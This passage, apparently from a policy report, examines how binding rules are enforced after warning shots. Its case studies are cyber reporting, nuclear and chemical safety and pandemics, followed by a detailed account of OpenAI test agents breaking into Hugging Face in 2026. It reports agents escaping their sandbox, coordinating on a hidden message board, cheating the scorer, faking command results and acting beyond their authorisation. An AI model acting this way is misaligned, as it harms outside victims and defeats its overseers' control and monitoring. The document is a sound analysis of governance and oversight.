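Durable enforcement is probably the weakest of the five stages. One reason is that a few people with a lot at stake organise more easily than many people with a little at stake, as the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a testing rule would cost each of five AI developers $200 million, each will pay lawyers to attend every consultation. The public might gain a slightly lower chance of disaster, which could be worth far more in total, but few people will read a 400-page draft for their small share of that benefit. An incident in the news can make up for this imbalance while parliament is voting, but usually not two years later, when the agency is arguing about definitions.

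A rule that prevents accidents also removes the most visible evidence that it is needed. Nobody reports on an explosion that an inspector prevented, but the cost of inspections appears in every annual budget. After ten years without an accident, critics can call the rule unnecessary, and its defenders will struggle to show that accidents would have happened without it.

A rule can become harder to repeal once companies have spent money to comply with it. A company that has bought the safety equipment gains less from repeal, and may even want its competitors to have to buy it too. A rule should therefore be most vulnerable between its adoption and the day companies have to start paying to comply.

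### A reporting law without a definition

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software. The US government later blamed Russian intelligence for the attack, which had given the hackers access to several federal agencies for months. No general law required FireEye to tell the government what it had found. The following May, criminals locked computers belonging to Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), concerns after attacks like these led Congress to replace voluntary reporting with a compulsory system.

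Congress acted fairly quickly, and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. It requires companies to report a serious cyberattack to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. But as of November 2026, neither requirement had taken effect.

The delay follows from how Congress wrote the law. The U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022) defines a "covered cyber incident" as a substantial incident that meets the criteria in a final rule from CISA's director. The same rule decides which companies have to report and when the duties start. Congress listed some minimum elements for the definition, such as a substantial loss of confidentiality or a disruption of business operations. The duty to report ransom payments also can't start without the rule, even though Congress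 defined a ransom payment itself and a company would almost always know whether it had made one.

CISA published a proposal in April 2024. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, describe its four criteria for a reportable incident:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems;
- a serious effect on safety and resilience;
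- a significant disruption of operations;
- a significant compromise through a third party, such as a software supplier.

Any one of these would be enough, even if the attack hit a system that was not itself critical. Companies objected that CISA would be overwhelmed by reports of little value. They also objected to the number of businesses covered, which CISA had estimated at about 316,000, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Many of these businesses already report to other agencies. The law excuses a company from reporting the same attack twice only if CISA has an agreement with the other agency, and the proposal named no existing requirement that would qualify.

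CISA was supposed to finish its cyber incident reporting rule by October 2025. It missed that deadline and set a new target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It then planned public meetings for March and April, but had to postpone them when funding for its parent department lapsed. More than 1,200 people took part when the meetings were held in June. Fein and colleagues noticed that whenever speakers asked CISA to narrow the rule, officials asked for exact wording or objective criteria. CISA missed a September target too. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, almost five years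 after Congress passed the law, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

A broad definition could bring in so many trivial reports that they hide the important ones. But an attack like SolarWinds may look minor to each victim, and officials may see the whole campaign only by comparing many minor reports. CISA was apparently trying to do some of this comparison with voluntary reports when it added questions to its reporting form in November to help it connect attacks that seem unrelated.

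Congress made a mistake by having every duty depend on a final rule from CISA, with no fallback if the rule was late. Every month of delay saved companies trouble. Congress could have written a temporary definition that took effect automatically if CISA was late, which would have given companies a reason to want the final rule finished.

Even the finished rule will not cover near misses, because the statute excludes any event that "imminently, but not actually, jeopardizes" a computer system. Enforcement will also start gently. CISA can first ask a company for information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the case to the attorney general for a civil action. Other regulators cannot use the contents of a report to punish the company that sent it.

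Unsettled definitions could delay an AI law too. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an IST commentary on a legislative proposal from OpenAI, Khan (2026) points out that the proposal relies on the phrase "critical safety incident" and compares this with the four years spent failing to settle what counts under CIRCIA. California avoided the problem in SB 53 by defining the term in the statute, so the reporting duty could begin on a fixed date in January 2026.

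### The American nuclear rule after Fukushima

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also acted quickly after a disaster and then took years to issue the permanent rule. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima meltdowns, it ordered American plants to prepare for accidents worse than they were designed to withstand. Plants had to have ways to cool the reactor if a flood or earthquake knocked out the normal systems, and reliable instruments to show the water level in used-fuel pools. Companies bought portable pumps and generators and stored some of them in shared depots.

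The NRC also asked each plant to recalculate its flood and earthquake hazards with current data. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* reports that about two-thirds of plants faced flood hazards greater than those they were originally designed for. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, the new estimate for flooding from intense local rain was more than 25 feet above the original design level. The Union of Concerned Scientists has long criticised the NRC, but the figures came from the plants' own studies.

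In 2015 the commissioners approved a staff recommendation that plants take the new flood estimates into account in their emergency preparations. The staff included this requirement in a draft of the final rule, which they sent to the commissioners in December 2016. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to remove the requirement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis* records that the commissioners also removed compulsory drills and parts of the training requirements. Official guidance still describes drills as one acceptable way to comply.

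The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*, published in August 2019, mostly makes the 2012 orders permanent and extends them to future plants. The companies had therefore already paid for most of what it required. The part that would have cost them more was dropped before publication. The cost of refitting old reactors had similarly helped to defeat the Swiss treaty amendment in 2015.

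The majority based its legal argument on the NRC's "backfit" policy, which requires the regulator to justify new demands on plants it has already licensed, usually by showing that the extra safety is worth the cost. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), the commission held that an existing process, in which the NRC reviews each plant's new estimates and can order changes, would address the flood and earthquake risks. A plant-by-plant approach is not unreasonable, since one plant may need a higher wall and another may need nothing.

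Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reports that Stephen Burns, one of the two dissenting commissioners, replied that the vote would "significantly weaken what will be the agency's most enduring action" after Fukushima. A general rule applies to every plant until the NRC changes it through a public process, whereas a plant-by-plant review depends on officials who keep asking, and outsiders will find it much harder to notice if they stop. Power Magazine reports that the NRC had told 33 plants to complete detailed studies of their earthquake risk by December 2019. The timing of the vote was therefore also odd, because the commissioners dropped the general duty before all of those studies were due.

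In this case the NRC had expert staff, legal authority and clear definitions, but the rule still lost its most expensive requirement before it was adopted. Adoption came almost eight years after the accident. Even the narrower rule may not last, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months.

### The chemical-accident rule

On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser business in the small town of West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them volunteer firefighters and other emergency responders, and damaged a school and a nursing home. That August, President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve chemical safety.

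The main result was a revision of the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Risk Management Program, which covers roughly 12,000 sites that hold dangerous chemicals. The EPA issued the new rule in January 2017, a week before Obama left office. After an accident, a site would have to look for the underlying cause and hire an outside auditor. Refineries, paper mills and chemical manufacturers would have to study whether a safer process or chemical was available. Sites would also have to coordinate with local fire services, whose members had died at West partly because they did not know what they were facing.

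The EPA did not add ammonium nitrate, the substance that exploded, to the programme's list of dangerous chemicals, so the rule's new duties would not have applied to it. In May 2016 federal fire investigators had concluded that somebody started the fire deliberately, and opponents argued that this weakened the case for the rule. But arson does not explain why tonnes of explosive material were stored in a wooden building near a school.

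In 2017, under President Trump, the EPA postponed the rule for 20 months. A federal appeals court threw out the postponement in August 2018 because the agency had no authority to suspend a safety rule for that long while reconsidering it. In December 2019 the EPA repealed the requirements for outside audits, studies of safer technology and the expanded search for causes. It estimated that this would save about $88 million a year. It kept most of the required coordination with local fire services, which costs much less.

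In March 2024, the EPA under President Biden restored the repealed duties and strengthened some of them. A year later, with Trump back in office, the agency announced that it would reopen the rule.

The rules' compliance dates mattered as much as their contents. The 2017 rule gave companies until March 2021 to begin the expensive parts, and the EPA repealed those parts in 2019. The 2024 rule gave companies until May 2027, and the EPA began to reconsider it in 2025. More than thirteen years after the explosion, the EPA had twice adopted a requirement that companies study safer technology, but no company had yet had to do so under either rule.

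Long deadlines serve a reasonable purpose, since the supply of qualified auditors is limited and a refinery cannot redesign a process in a month. But a deadline after the next presidential election gives companies a good reason to wait. If the EPA had made the largest sites comply within a year, some would have paid for their studies before the administration changed, and repeal would have saved them less. The NRC's orders after Fukushima worked roughly this way, because plants had already bought the pumps by the time the commissioners voted.

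### Three epidemics and a treaty

When governments revised the International Health Regulations after SARS, they required every country to build the capacity to detect and respond to disease by 2012. By 2014, only about a third of countries had told the World Health Organization (WHO) that they had done so. The WHO could not inspect the others without an invitation, and it could not penalize them.

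In 2014 Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, three poor countries with very weak health systems, and the outbreak killed more than 11,000 people. The WHO did not declare an international emergency until August, nearly five months after health officials had confirmed the outbreak. The Option Space notes that experts afterwards called for better preparation and coordination, but governments agreed no new binding treaty. A large part of the problem was that countries had not carried out their existing duties, which had already been binding for years.

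COVID-19 exposed another weakness. A country that reports an outbreak promptly may suffer more than one that hides it, since nobody fined a country for reporting late. In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant and told the world within days. Dozens of governments then banned flights from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice, and the countries that had reported early lost tourists.

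WHO members agreed to negotiate a new treaty that December, while Omicron was spreading, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under the agreement, countries should improve surveillance, protect health workers and help each other obtain vaccines. Its most ambitious part is a planned exchange in which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous viruses. In return, participating drug companies would make 20 per cent of their production of vaccines and medicines available to the WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

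Governments adopted the agreement, but it takes effect only after sixty countries ratify it. They left the details of the exchange to an annex, and no country could sign the agreement until they had settled it. Even once the treaty is in force, the WHO will have no direct means of enforcing it, and the text expressly denies WHO staff any power to order a country to change its laws, close its borders or impose a lockdown. Many governments would have refused to join otherwise. Members can still review each other's progress, which may embarrass a government that does nothing.

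The United States took no part in the treaty's final negotiations. It rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations in July 2025, and its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026. The treaty therefore lacks the country with the largest drug industry, which particularly weakens the exchange of virus samples for medicines. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, which made it expensive to stay out, and helps poorer members pay for substitutes.

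### Who can enforce an AI law

The European Union has stronger powers over AI developers than any other government that has passed laws on them. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

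The Commission appears to have issued no public fine or withdrawal order in the first two months. This is weak evidence of how strict it will be, because it must investigate and hear the company's side before it can impose a fine. The number of enforcement staff is a better early sign. The Commission's AI Office had roughly 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on research funding and industrial policy rather than supervision.

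Political support may be a bigger problem than staff. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports Leicht's argument that the EU has repeatedly delayed the AI Act's implementation and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Legislators have already postponed the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until at least December 2027. They did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, but almost all the companies concerned are American, so a large fine could quickly become part of a trade dispute.

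American states have started with smaller penalties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year earns that in less than half an hour, so publicity may deter it more than the fine does. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with developers registering from November 2026. An office in the state's financial regulator will supervise developers, and fines can reach $3 million for a repeated violation. Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315.

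These laws may not last long enough for anyone to judge them. OpenAI's proposal, which Khan examines, would copy the main state duties into a federal law and then override the states. Khan is concerned that Congress can cancel state laws on the day it votes, while the federal tests meant to replace them would take years to develop. There is also no agreed way to measure some of the dangers, including loss of control. Until those tests are ready, companies could be under neither system.

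The proposed federal law would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models before their release. But the center could not block a release, and if it did not finish its evaluation by a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The strength of the requirement would depend on whether the center had enough staff to keep up with every new model. A government could weaken the requirement by cutting the center's budget, without repealing anything. Anthropic has proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests, though this would also require staff able to run the tests in time.

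OpenAI's proposal would also require annual outside audits. Khan points out that the auditors would check whether a company followed its own safety framework. They would not judge whether the framework was strict enough, or whether the company had redacted too much from its public reports, citing security or trade secrets. A regulator could check the redactions if companies had to give it the full reports confidentially.

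Most governments outside the United States and China are even further from being able to enforce anything against a developer. In the twenty-jurisdiction survey, only 22 per cent of the recorded provisions were in binding law. About four in five of the bodies responsible for governing these models had mandates that predated general-purpose AI. Only the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost all the surveyed bodies that evaluate models were set up without the power to act on their findings.

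Counting provisions gives a minor reporting clause the same weight as a power to ban a model. A body that can only investigate may still be useful if a regulator can act on its findings, as the FAA can on the NTSB's. In most of the countries surveyed, an institute that found a dangerous fault in a model would have no such regulator to report it to. It could tell the developer and publish a warning, but the developer could still release the model.

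## The AI agent break-ins of 2026, stage by stage

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. People in AI governance had expected an incident roughly like this for years. The companies involved disclosed it within days, while legislators were already drafting rules for frontier AI. The response is therefore probably the best test so far of whether a warning shot leads to binding rules.

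### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well the company's models could exploit software flaws. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI ran the models with weaker safeguards than its released products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but agents found ways to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet.

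Agents that were stuck began to look for answers on other companies' computers. On 9 July one of them broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. The next day another found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet, and on 11 July agents got into Hugging Face's servers. They ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

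OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of an unreleased research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

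Many of the agents had already found the answers by cheating. They had read a paper about the test and reasoned that the automatic scorer might reject an answer if it detected the cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could get around it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

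The known harm was small. Hugging Face said the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The company found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, or the software it distributes. OpenAI adds that some agents copied private test data into a public dataset, and that the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

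These accounts of the damage come from the two companies involved, although OpenAI had outside advisers check its understanding. The METR and Redwood researchers took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They did not examine how far the break-in went, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned fixes would work. Outsiders therefore have better evidence about what the agents were trying to do than about how much damage they did.

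### Two months of missed signs

OpenAI could have recognised the problem much earlier. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since 12 May, and in late May an internal team noticed this and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The security staff who responded did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. They closed the gaps they could see and rebuilt the service, incidentally erasing the messages, and OpenAI resumed its tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

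Hugging Face noticed the intruders before OpenAI did. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, when agents were attacking the company's own research systems. Its investigators connected this activity to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

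The victim's disclosure mattered because California's law would probably not have required OpenAI to report an escape that injured nobody. If the agents had broken into a company that had weaker monitoring or wanted to avoid bad publicity, the public might have learned about the incident much later.

### Similar incidents at other companies

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta and Google later disclosed intrusions by their own models. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the known targets included government websites by the end of September. Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census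 Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack the Education Department's website.

METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The category is broad, and an agent that fakes a test result is much less alarming than one that breaks into a company. Still, with so many incidents, it is hard to blame the Hugging Face break-in on one careless developer.

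### How people read the incident

Hugging Face's staff gave a fairly mild account. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it worked out what it could do. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. On this reading, OpenAI ran a dangerous test in a badly sealed environment and should seal the next one properly.

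OpenAI went further and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It wrote that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody directed. The admission was frank, but it may also have suited OpenAI to have people discuss the dangers of capable AI in general instead of the signs the company had missed since May. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

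The agents' lack of malice does not make the incident much less worrying as a warning about loss of control. People who worry about loss of control mostly expect a system to do harm while pursuing some other goal, and these agents did that. Some also knew they were probably exceeding their instructions. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then reasoned that it might still help with the goal. An equally persistent but more capable agent could do far more damage.

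The break-in therefore meets all four conditions for a warning shot. It happened, its harm was limited, it shared a mechanism with a larger danger, and governments learned of it. The forum reader was right to see it as the event that *Preparing for a warning shot* had described.

It is less clear what developers should change. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during one of the main model's training runs. Training also rewarded some of this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to do the same in the security tests. If so, better-sealed tests would contain the behaviour without removing its cause. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

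### The response, by date

The table lists the main events and the stage to which each belongs. A bill counts as institutional engagement until it becomes law.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Stage | Connection with the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Two members of Congress release the draft that became the FRONTIER Act | Institutional engagement | None, since it came earlier |
| 6 July | Illinois's audit law, SB 315, is signed | Binding mandate | None, since it came earlier |
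| 16–21 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, and OpenAI admits responsibility | Recognition | Direct |
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | Institutional engagement | Drafts already existed |
| 2 August | The European Commission can start fining developers of general-purpose models | Binding mandate | None, since the date was set in 2024 |
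| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Voluntary company action | Partly a response |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | Recognition | Direct |
| 25 September | The United States announces an AI dialogue with China | Institutional engagement | Unclear |
| 29 September | Six chief executives sign the White House accord | Non-binding recommendation | Probably in part a response to the year's incidents |
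| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on rogue AI agents | Institutional engagement | Direct |
| 30 September | An official confirms the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies | Institutional engagement | Reportedly began earlier |
| 1 October | Nextgov reports a new Senate bill on liability for hacking by AI agents | Institutional engagement | Direct |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | | One of many issues |
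| 4 December | Congress has still not passed a frontier AI law | | |

The break-in deserves less credit for the bills that followed than the order of events suggests. The AI Kill Switch Act is the clearest example. Its draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything publicly, although its sponsors cited the break-in when they introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's admission. The FRONTIER Act grew out of an even earlier draft, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) announced on 4 June.

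State AI laws were not necessarily responses to the July break-in either. The Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 in May, before it happened. California adopted AI laws in September, but its legislators normally have to introduce bills by February, so most of those bills probably existed months before the break-in. The break-in could still have affected them, because California legislators can rewrite a bill late in the session and sometimes replace its whole text. Comparing each bill's wording before and after July would help show whether it did. For example, a clause about escapes during testing that first appeared in August would be good evidence that the break-in influenced the bill.

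The break-in more plausibly drew more attention to existing proposals. Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), a California Democrat and the chief sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, argued on 6 August that continuing hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass the bill that year. This is close to what Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict, since the proposals had been written before the incident drew attention to them.

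### Hearings and investigations

The Senate hearing on 30 September was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, argued that AI is a product and that companies that make it recklessly should pay for the harm it does. He had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

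The witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who had defined warning shots by whether they change sceptics' minds. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that courts could already apply ordinary law on negligence and unfair business practices to AI. He added that hacking laws might be harder to use, because some require proof of intent and legislators wrote them with human criminals in mind. Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work.

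The hearing ended without an agreed next step, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Hawley had announced the day before the hearing that he would propose a liability bill, and by 1 October he and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced one. It would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). This bill is more plausibly a product of the break-ins than the two that House members introduced in July.

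The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is harder to count as a response to the break-in, because Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part. An official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

### Company pauses and the White House accord

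The companies made the fastest changes. OpenAI locked away the research model that had led the attack and delayed some of its largest training runs. In August it announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic halted security tests by outside groups and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models after an agent got past internet restrictions during training.

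Each week without training gave competitors time to catch up, so the pauses are good evidence that a warning shot can change what a company does. But OpenAI attributed its new safeguards both to the break-in and to the abilities of its next model, Astra, so it might have slowed down without the break-in. The companies also decided for themselves when to stop and when to resume. In its August report, OpenAI promised to pace the development of new capabilities "when needed", which leaves OpenAI to decide when that is.

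On 29 September President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. It says that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely, and it describes layers of controls that companies should put in place, including internal and external audits. The accord did not rule out later regulation but relied mostly on voluntary measures, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

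Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, replied at the next day's hearing that a company could choose to stop being morally bound. Anthropic's removal of its own promise to pause, seven months earlier, supports his point. The accord could still lead to binding rules if legislators write its audits into law, as California did with the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. But it could also become a substitute for binding rules, and Krishnan already describes the White House and the industry as preferring voluntary commitments to Hawley's liability rules.

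### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the companies behind the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to stop those systems. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

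The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring these companies to be able to cut off a user, suspend access or shut a system down. Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. After such an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and it could challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

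Penalties would reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that received such an order would also have to preserve the model's weights and records of what it had done, which would help investigators.

The short deadline for the rules looks unrealistic. The department would write them through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which by November had spent more than four years on its rule for reporting cyberattacks. As under the law behind that rule, companies' main duties would depend on the agency finishing its rules, and the draft includes no temporary rule in case the agency is late.

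### Why the bill might miss the break-in

The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find its weaknesses. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since developers should not have to report every alarming thing a model does in a test designed to bring out such behavior. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test.

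A regulator could answer that the test ended when the agents escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not under OpenAI's control. That is a good argument, but the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on the test's tasks, and that the whole episode was part of a test that went wrong.

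Even if the exclusion did not apply, the harm was probably below the bill's damage threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The incident could still qualify as a loss of control, since the agents pursued goals OpenAI had not intended. It might also qualify as concealment from a monitoring system. The outside investigators found agents faking the results of their own commands in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts they studied, although all the cases they saw were tests that were easy to notice.

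The bill also covers companies that offer a powerful system to others, but the model that led the attack was for internal use only. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would apply to such an incident. OpenAI might be covered because of its other products, but a shutdown order for those products would have done little to stop the research model.

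The department could fix some of this without Congress, because the bill lets it update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system every year, but it could not update the definition of an incident this way. Congress could solve the problem by adding one sentence that ends the testing exclusion as soon as a system acts outside the environment its developer authorised. The sponsors wrote their draft before the break-in was publicly disclosed, which may explain why it lacks such a sentence.

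### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would probably cover the Hugging Face break-in more clearly. It lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, with no exclusion for testing. Only the separate clause on models that deceive their developers excludes tests designed to bring out the behaviour. But the bill doesn't define loss of control in its list of terms, so a company could still dispute whether it had occurred.

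Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes a bill that would place more duties on larger developers. The bill counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents and publish information about new models. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual outside audit of whether they follow it. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period, would have to let a licensed independent organisation assess whether their safeguards are good enough.

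This assessment would do more than check whether a company follows its own policy. But under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor who expected a model to cure several diseases might therefore accept a considerable chance of disaster.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding, and violations could cost up to $10 million a day. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through this process, so they could not improvise as they did with Fable 5. The power might not have applied to the agents at Hugging Face, since the bill uses the same high casualty and damage thresholds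 for catastrophic risk as SB 53.

### The dispute over state law

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law this clause is aimed at. States could keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules for people who use AI.

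Supporters want one national standard. Scott Peters, a Democrat who sponsors the bill, contrasts its uniform rules with a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte. A developer that had to audit the same model under fifty sets of rules would waste some effort. The June draft went further and would have banned state rules on AI development for three years. It drew objections from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

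The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal so far. But in a statement published by Capitol Releases, it asked Congress not to override state laws until their federal replacements are ready. Under the bill, a new official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and companies would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. If the state laws lapsed before the federal rules took effect, developers could have fewer duties than before Congress acted.

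The disagreement has since split the bill's supporters. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. Lieu also says he would reject federal rules that override stricter state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The outline would also require more incident reporting, and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

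### Why opponents resist binding rules

Most Republicans at the September hearing were worried about China. Senator Joni Ernst said the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind, and Senator Rick Scott made a similar argument. AP reports that Trump regards the industry as critical to global competition and to the American stock market, and he has encouraged companies to police themselves.

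This argument has some force against rules that would delay a model for months. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and an American shutdown order could not recall a model that people abroad had already downloaded. But the argument is much weaker against requiring developers to be able to switch off their own systems, which should cost a large developer very little.

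Others accept a kill switch but do not want the government to control it. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed one that companies would operate themselves. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that any other AI bill would be impossible before the election and unlikely soon after it. Opponents of government control can reasonably cite the Fable 5 suspension, in which officials acted against one company on evidence they did not publish. But a switch that only the developer can use does not help if the developer hesitates or, like OpenAI in early July, has not understood what its agents are doing.

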